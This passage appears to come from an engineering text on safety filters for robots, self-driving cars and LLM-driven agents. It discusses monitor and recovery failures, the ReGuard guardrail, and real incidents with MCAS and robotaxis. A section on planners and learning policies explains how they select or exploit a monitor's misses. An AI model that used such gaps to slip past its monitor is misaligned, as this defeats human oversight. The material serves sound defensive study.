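### Replacing one part at a time

Engineers can tell more clearly whether the monitor or the recovery is failing in a particular system by replacing them one at a time. They first run the system from a fixed set of starting states and count the failures. They then repeat the runs twice, once with a near-perfect monitor and the original recovery, and once with the original monitor and a near-perfect recovery. The part whose replacement prevents more failures is the one to improve first.

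In a simulator, backup-policy shielding provides the near-perfect monitor, since the computer can try the existing recovery after every proposed action. The near-perfect recovery can be a policy that receives the true state, a long search for an escape, or a skilled person at the controls. The table applies the test to two badly designed braking filters at 20 m/s, both of which let the car crash:

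| Original filter | With a perfect monitor | With a perfect recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road, full braking from 35 m | Brakes at 60 m and stops | Crashes |
| Dry road, gentle braking (2 m/s²) from 35 m | Brakes at 110 m and stops | Stops |

Only a better monitor prevents the crash on the wet road, but either a better monitor or a better recovery prevents it on the dry road, so counting crashes there doesn't show which of the two failed.

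This is a general weakness of the test. By the proof above, an exact monitor prevents every failure from a recoverable starting state, however poor the recovery is. Engineers who count only failures will therefore tend to blame the monitor too often. They should also count completed tasks. If the car on the dry road has to hold 20 m/s until it is 50 m from the obstacle, the perfect monitor with gentle brakes starts slowing it 60 m too early every time, while full braking lets it complete the task. Engineers should also count separately the runs that start outside the recoverable set, where only a better recovery can help.

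Several experiments amount to half of this test. Cao and Bansal's pessimistic filter and the SEVI critic both reduced failures by changing only the monitor and keeping an existing recovery. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment for object extraction, where it would show how many of the 98% were late alarms. One could restart the recovery from progressively earlier moments of each failed run and count the runs it saves.

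### When refusing to act causes the harm

If a language model is driving a car, blocking its output leaves the car uncontrolled, so Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail, ReGuard, that takes over instead. In their driving simulation, a vehicle has to pass between obstacles. The language model reads a text description of distances and angles, then chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained with the discounted reachability equation to learn the monitor and the recovery together.

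In the first test, each recovery steered for the whole run. A reference policy received the vehicle's true state instead of text. Two other recoveries learned from ratings of single actions. For one, the ratings were based on the reference policy's choices, and for the other, a language model gave the ratings.

| Recovery | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
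| Trained on the reference policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two GPT models are old and had no training on this task, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. ReGuard's scores are more informative, because its monitor did well on one measure and badly on another. Compared with the reference policy on whether any escape was possible, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.99, although F1 can be high simply because most states are safe. But it caught only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own recovery then failed. The monitor had apparently learned where a very good driver could still escape, but it was supposed to identify where ReGuard's own, weaker recovery would succeed.

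Next, the researchers used the guardrails to protect three other language models that were driving. One guardrail had a monitor modeled on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. When the monitor raised an alarm, the simulation stopped. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation removed the moving car before it could crash. The guardrail didn't help the car reach its goal more often.

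Combining this monitor with the recovery that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when always in control still did not improve the success rate much. This second half of the replacement test clearly shows that the monitor was the problem. The monitor looked only one step ahead, so the car was often beyond saving when the recovery took over. At 20 m/s, a braking car with a monitor that looked only a tenth of a second ahead would get its alarm 2 m from the obstacle. ReGuard, whose monitor looks further ahead, had the highest success rate with all three driving models.

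### When the driver ignores the advice

The same study contains a case where the recovery is clearly the harder part. Here the guardrail can't steer and can only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers told the guardrail which way the car should turn, so it only had to phrase the advice. One version of the driver had no particular personality, and another listened only to advice that seemed urgent. The table shows how often the car failed:

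| Driver | No advice | Advice when the monitor raises an alarm | Advice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Listens only if it seems urgent | 67.8% | 57.1% | 46.5% |

When the guardrail gives advice at every step, no alarm can come too late. The ordinary driver then failed about as often as the reference policy did when it steered the car itself (13.2%). The stubborn driver still failed in 46.5% of runs, 31 percentage points more than the ordinary driver, even though the guardrail's advice was correct. Switching from occasional to constant advice reduced the stubborn driver's failures by only 11 points, so persuading this driver was a bigger problem than timing the advice. The exact split between the two problems is uncertain because the simulated driver may not respond as a person would, and constant advice also helps with reaching the goal.

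In Pandya and colleagues' shopping simulation, the danger is easy to see. An agent has a full cart and a budget of $50, and it can remove at most five items before checkout. The cart is recoverable if the total without its five most expensive items is within the budget. Suppose the items cost $20, $18, $15, $12, $10, $9, $8 and $7, for a total of $99. Removing the five most expensive leaves $24, but removing the five cheapest leaves $53, which is over budget.

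In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters made this kind of mistake when it removed items but failed to predict that the larger ones it left would exceed the budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained Llama models with four or five. The sample is small, and ReGuard beat the best Llama models by only two carts. The errors also reflect the models' limits more than the problem's difficulty, because a programmer could write both the boundary and the recovery in a few lines.

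### A critic that detects danger but cannot escape it

A learned critic can be an excellent monitor but a poor guide to recovery. Ahmed and Begum (2026) show this in *TAIL-Safe* with a robot arm that imitates human demonstrations to pick up candy or put an object in a bowl. Their critic *Q* gives each action a score that is negative if the run will probably fail. It combines measures of whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. Like a safety value function, *Q* returns the lowest combined score expected over the rest of the run, but it assumes that the task policy stays in control.

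When the score of a proposed action is negative, the recovery repeatedly shifts the action in the direction that raises the score fastest:

*a* ← *a* + η∇*Q*/‖∇*Q*‖.

Here ∇*Q* is the slope of the score with respect to the action, and η = 0.05 is the size of each shift. The recovery stops when the score is no longer negative or after ten shifts. Suppose an action is a single number with the score *Q* = 0.2 − 2|*a* − 0.5|, and the policy proposes *a* = 0.3, which scores −0.2. The first shift moves the action to 0.35 and raises the score to −0.1. The second moves the action to 0.40 and raises the score to 0, so the robot carries out the corrected action. If the score were −0.2 for every action near 0.3, the critic would raise the same alarm, but the slope would be zero and the recovery would have no direction in which to shift the action.

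For comparison, the researchers trained a critic of the second kind, with the same type of network but only a safe-or-unsafe label for each step. It was a nearly perfect monitor, ranking a random unsafe action below a random safe one 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for TAIL-Safe's critic. But the same function almost never worked for recovery. Its slope was nearly zero for 97.4% of unsafe actions, and following it led to a safe action only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe.

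TAIL-Safe avoids the flat regions by training the score to fall as an action moves away from one that succeeded. In a separate test starting from 200 unsafe states, recovery worked 20% of the time without this training or any limit on the critic's steepness. The limit alone raised this to 35%, and adding the training raised it to 100%. The average number of shifts fell from 170 to 2.

In these comparisons, "safe" means that a learned critic approved the corrected action, so runs of the whole task are better evidence. With objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30°, the unprotected policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs in simulation and on the real arm. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 200 simulated runs and all 50 real runs of each task. The figures for the unprotected policy can't be exact, since 25% of 50 runs would be 12.5 successes, but the improvement is too large for this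 to matter.

Ahmed and Begum report that the critic becomes unreliable when objects move farther than this. They trained it in a simulator built from photographs, and the simulator had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. If the critic makes the same mistake, no alarm sounds and the recovery never starts, because both depend on the same score.

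## How monitor errors change what the agent does

The log of a filtered agent usually contains the monitor's score, the action the task policy proposed, the action the agent took and the outcome. It doesn't contain what the score should have been, so engineers have to infer the monitor's errors from the agent's behavior. A complete miss is the easiest to recognize, because the agent fails without an alarm. Other errors can look like a bad recovery or a bad task policy.

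### Alarms that come too late

If an engineer has set the braking car's monitor for dry asphalt and the road is wet, the log shows an alarm 35 m from the obstacle, full braking and then a collision. The brakes may therefore appear to be at fault.

The safety value gives a better diagnosis. If the value is exact and the agent follows the best recovery, the value stays level after the alarm because it already accounts for that recovery. On the wet road, the monitor's value is 0 m when the alarm sounds, and then it falls. After the half-second delay and one second of full braking, the car is 7 m from the obstacle and still moving at 16 m/s. On a dry road it would need 16 m to stop from that speed, so the value has dropped to −9 m. The car braked as planned, so the monitor must have overestimated what braking could do. If the logged brake command had been weak, the recovery would be at fault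 instead.

Some lateness comes from delays in the machine. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator steers a humanoid robot, and a filter pulls the robot's tool back when it comes within 50 mm of a forbidden part. According to the robot's joint sensors, the gap was 49.04 to 49.97 mm when the first automatic returns began, so the tool overshot by less than 1 mm, probably because the arm lags behind its commands. The filter took up to 22 milliseconds per cycle, which hardly matters for a slow arm, but a car at 20 m/s travels 44 cm in that time.

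### Stalling

When false alarms stall an agent, its log shows many interventions, no failures and little progress. One useful figure is the share of time the task policy stays in control, which *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reports in a comparison of three filters that simulate a recovery. A low share doesn't prove that the alarms are false, because a weak recovery or work close to danger also leads to frequent interventions. The humanoid robot's filter changed 8% of the operator's commands in one arrangement of the switches and 27% in another, and the time the tool spent near the boundary also differed between the two.

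Engineers can identify the false alarms by replaying the blocked actions in a simulator and checking whether the recovery would still have succeeded.

Whether a false alarm causes a stall depends on the recovery that follows. The humanoid robot's filter can put the robot on hold with no time limit or automatic way out, so one unnecessary hold could stop the work until a person steps in. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several responses to the same alarm. Retreating from the hazard preserved much more task success than holding still. Making the smallest possible correction left considerably more danger without measurably improving success, because it could keep the robot's payload close to the boundary. All the responses used the same monitor and margin, so a better recovery can reduce stalling even if the monitor doesn't improve.

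### Repeated switching

An agent may also stall while constantly moving. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind an obstacle, the alarm zone extends 1 m from the obstacle, and the robot moves 10 cm per decision. From 1.05 m away, the task policy moves the robot to 0.95 m. The recovery moves it back to 1.05 m, and the task policy tries again. At 15 decisions per second, the recovery takes control 7.5 times per second and the robot makes no progress toward its goal.

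In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) trained a safety critic on random behavior and a recovery policy to minimize the critic's risk estimate, then kept both fixed while a simulated robot learned to navigate among obstacles. When an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the task policy pushed the robot toward the target and the recovery policy pushed it back, so it shuttled along the edge of the alarm zone. They call this the adversarial phenomenon, and the robot could get stuck this way even after training had converged. When the robot was between the obstacle and the target, both policies pushed the same way and the problem disappeared.

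Their remedy gives the task policy an extra reward for agreeing with the recovery when the risk is high:

extra reward = α *f*(*Q*) (*a* · *a*_rec).

Here *Q* is the critic's risk estimate, *f* rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product of the proposed action *a* and the recovery action *a*_rec is positive when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are opposed. With α = 1 and *f* = 0.8, the policy receives a penalty of 0.8 per step for driving straight against a recovery action of length 1, but no penalty for moving sideways around the obstacle.

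To see what the task policies had learned, the researchers switched the recovery off and tested them alone. The table gives average reward and cost, where cost counts time in unsafe states:

| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Filter | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Filter and extra reward, smooth *f* | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Filter and extra reward, *f* constant above the alarm threshold | 22.6 | 5.8 |

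The extra reward made the policies safer and only slightly reduced the reward they earned. However, the study didn't measure how often control switched, so it gives only indirect evidence that the remedy reduces switching. The robot violated more constraints during training when the extra reward was used without the filter, so the filter was still necessary.

A simpler remedy is to let the recovery keep control longer. If the robot in the example has to back up to at least 1.5 m before the task policy resumes, the recovery takes over 1.25 times per second instead of 7.5, but the robot still never gets around the obstacle. *Physical AI* lists rules for returning control among the requirements for safe switching.

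*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) explains why training with the filter running may not solve the problem. When the filter blocks a forward reach that a humanoid robot is trying to copy, the gap between the intended and actual hand positions encourages the robot to reach forward again, and its movements become jerky. Suppose the filter stops the hand at 40 cm. Proposals to reach 45 cm and 60 cm then lead to the same movement and earn the same reward, although the filter has to correct the first by 5 cm and the second by 20 cm. A reward based only on what the robot did therefore doesn't favor the smaller correction. The extra reward from 2023 avoids this problem because it depends on the proposed action.

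Back-and-forth behavior can also come from the agent's own changing priorities rather than from the filter. For example, an agent may alternate between a short risky route and a long safe one as its battery runs down. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) proposes detecting this by counting route changes in a sliding window and checking whether they coincide with changes in the agent's priorities while progress is slow. If the route changes coincide with alarms instead, the filter is the more likely cause.

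### How errors add up

A monitor with an independent 5% chance of missing each hazard has a 64% chance of missing at least one in 20. False alarms add up faster because the monitor makes many decisions. At 15 decisions per second, a 1% false-alarm rate gives 9 false alarms per minute.

Real errors are rarely independent, because successive camera images are nearly the same. If the false-alarm rate is still 1% but each false alarm lasts for 30 decisions, or two seconds, the agent is interrupted about once every 200 seconds instead of 9 times per minute.

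Misses can also share a cause. Suppose 10% of a car's trips are on wet roads, where its monitor misses 41% of hazards, and the rest are on dry roads, where it misses 1%. The average miss rate is still 5%. With 20 hazards per trip, the chance of at least one miss is almost 100% on a wet road and 18% on a dry one, or about 26% overall. That is much lower than the 64% it would be if each hazard had an independent 5% chance of being missed, but the expected number of misses per trip is the same, with most of them on wet roads.

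Repeated checks also help less when a monitor's errors are correlated. If a hazard stays in view for three decisions and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing it each time, it misses the hazard all three times only once in 8,000 cases. If the three images are nearly identical, that chance stays near 5%. Similarly, two independent monitors that each miss 5% of hazards would both miss only 0.25%, but two that rely on the same dirty camera may miss nearly the same ones.

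### When a planner selects the monitor's mistakes

These calculations assume that the agent's choice of actions doesn't depend on the monitor's errors. But a planner that picks the safest-looking plan tends to pick one whose risk the monitor underestimates. A recovery policy has the same problem when it favors actions whose risk its critic underestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally risky, and the monitor's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The safest-looking plan will then appear safer than it is by 2.5σ on average. The average is 1.5σ with 10 plans and 3.2σ with 1,000.

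If the monitor's error has a standard deviation σ of 2 m and every plan needs 1 m more than the available distance to stop, the plan with the best score appears to stop 4 m short of the obstacle. The monitor accepts this plan, even though its score is unbiased for each individual plan.

When the plans differ in real safety, selection also does some good. If their true margins have standard deviation τ, the chosen plan's score is about 2.5√(σ² + τ²) above the average. A share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that advantage is error, so the score overstates the plan's safety by

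2.5σ²/√(σ² + τ²).

With σ = τ = 2 m, the chosen plan looks 7.1 m safer than average but is only 3.5 m safer. A designer who knows σ and τ can correct for this by halving each plan's apparent advantage over the average. Errors that all plans share, such as a wrong friction value, don't affect the choice, but this correction doesn't remove them.

A planner that optimizes only for speed can exploit misses too. Suppose it considers 100 routes, of which 20 are hazardous shortcuts faster than any safe route, and takes the fastest one that the monitor accepts. If the monitor misses each shortcut with an independent probability of 5%, the planner takes a hazardous route 64% of the time, because the monitor accepts at least one shortcut that often, even though it passed its test with a 5% miss rate.

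A policy that learns against a fixed monitor can raise the monitor's miss rate over the course of training. For example, a monitor might always block one dangerous gap and always accept another. If the policy tries both equally often, the miss rate is 50%. Once the policy learns that it can get through only the accepted gap, it stops trying the other, and the miss rate rises to 100%. This happens only if failures reduce the policy's reward very little or are too rare to affect learning. If every passage through the accepted gap ended in a heavily penalized crash, the policy would learn to avoid that gap too.

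Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly in a safety filter. A suitable experiment would keep the monitor fixed, train a policy against it, and check at intervals what share of the policy's hazardous proposals the monitor misses. Wang, Yuan and Ren did keep their critic fixed while the task policy learned, but they don't report this share. Their filtered training halved the policy's cost compared with unfiltered training, so any exploitation of the critic's errors did not outweigh the filter's benefit.

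### How filtering changes later training data

A filter also affects the data engineers use to retrain its monitor. As with safety critics, a missed danger leads to a failure that engineers can use to correct the monitor, but a false alarm blocks the action that would have shown the alarm was false.

The log may still contain indirect evidence that an alarm came early. If the car traveling at 20 m/s brakes at 60 m on a dry road, it stops with 25 m to spare, so an engineer who records the remaining distance can see that the alarm came 25 m early. Recording only "no collision" discards this information.

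Careless retraining can also erase a correct warning. Suppose 100 early recordings show a robot approaching a slippery patch, and 20 end in a fall. After the engineers install a filter, the robot approaches the patch another 10,000 times, and the recovery prevents a fall each time. In the combined data, only 0.2% of approaches end in a fall. A monitor trained to predict these outcomes from the state alone may classify the approach as safe and stop raising the alarm, so the robot starts to fall again.

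A critic that rates actions avoids this if its data pair each outcome with the action the robot took, as in Recovery RL. If the data pair the outcome with the blocked action instead, the critic learns that the dangerous action is safe. Engineers can also store old failures separately, or test blocked actions in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Testing every blocked action on the real robot would risk the falls the filter is meant to prevent.

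### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to improve its handling, but it was structured like a safety filter. It monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle became too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

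On October 29, 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the plane's automatic trim system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for 10 seconds after the flaps had retracted. The pilots countered with their trim switches, and about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight, it did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few inputs, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a similar sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 when its left sensor read 59° higher than the right. All 157 people on board died.

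The detection error was a false alarm. The aircraft had two sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), lists this reliance on one sensor as a separate safety issue, and Boeing fixed it by making the software use both.

The recovery also had errors. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its current position, and the system could repeat the command as long as the sensor reading stayed high. Repeated commands could move the stabilizer so far that the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, which pilots move with the column. Boeing's revised software allows one activation for each high-angle event and stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough control. These changes would limit the harm from a false alarm even if the detection error remained.

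The previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault. Its captain noticed the automatic trimming and disabled it with two cutout switches. When he turned the system back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew flew to their destination with manual trim. The false alarm was therefore survivable once the automatic response was off. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches, but their aircraft was already badly out of trim. The recorded data suggest that the switches were back on shortly before the final nose-down command.

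Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter an unwanted nose-down command. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that the pilots on all three flights had not responded as Boeing assumed. In effect, the pilots were a backup monitor for MCAS, and the fault that triggered it also made their job harder.

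Neither kind of error fully explains the accidents. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators' final report lists nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. According to the FAA, technicians had also miscalibrated the replacement sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody caught the mistake.

### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

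On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked hard but hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

The car's alarm did detect a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the car had also tracked the pedestrian accurately before the impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car then lost track of her because most of her body was outside the view of its laser sensors.

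Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between stopping in place and pulling over, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred. It misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. The car had already stopped and could have made the right recovery by staying still. This is strong evidence that recognizing danger can be harder than responding to it, although the software misjudged the kind of danger rather than when to act.

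The choice of recovery was still partly to blame. Pulling over safely requires knowing that nobody is under or beside the car, whereas staying put requires much less information. A rule to stay still whenever the car had lost track of a nearby person would have prevented the dragging, even if the collision was mislabeled. Such a rule would sometimes do harm, because another car may hit the stationary one.

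Cruise chose to update the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still in this accident. It estimated that, without the update, similar collisions with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal the error.

### Many robotaxis stopping at once

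A blackout on December 20, 2025, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait until they get an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the blackout. But the blackout made many cars ask for help at once, and the remote staff fell behind. In a later filing, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area over 11 hours and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

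The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. It also reports 63 manual retrievals, consistent with Waymo's percentage. One stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

Correlated requests can overwhelm a recovery that normally works. Suppose 30 remote workers each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 90 requests per minute. At 60 requests per minute, cars seldom wait long. At 120, the backlog grows by 30 requests per minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than three minutes. (These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car.) Even if each car's chance of asking unnecessarily were low on average, the system would still fail when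 all the cars faced the same problem at once.

On the detection side, the cars asked for help at many intersections that they could apparently have crossed without it. Waymo blamed confirmation rules from its early deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet. It now marks blackout areas so that its cars ask for help less often, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. On the recovery side, one car can wait safely on a quiet street, but it isn't safe for the city when many cars wait in the way of emergency vehicles. Some cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Fewer requests would reduce the number of stops, but any car that did stop would still need a quick answer or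 somewhere better to wait.

In another mass stoppage, on March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports in *Fortune*. Police attributed it to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That explanation is too vague to show whether the cause was a false alarm or a breakdown in the cars or their network. Stopping in the middle of a road was a poor recovery in either case.

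Waymo has since had problems that look more like misses. In November 2026, California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). In one incident, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Days after the order, Waymo recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. After the blackout, the company had said it would make its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", but these reports don't connect that change to the freeway incidents.
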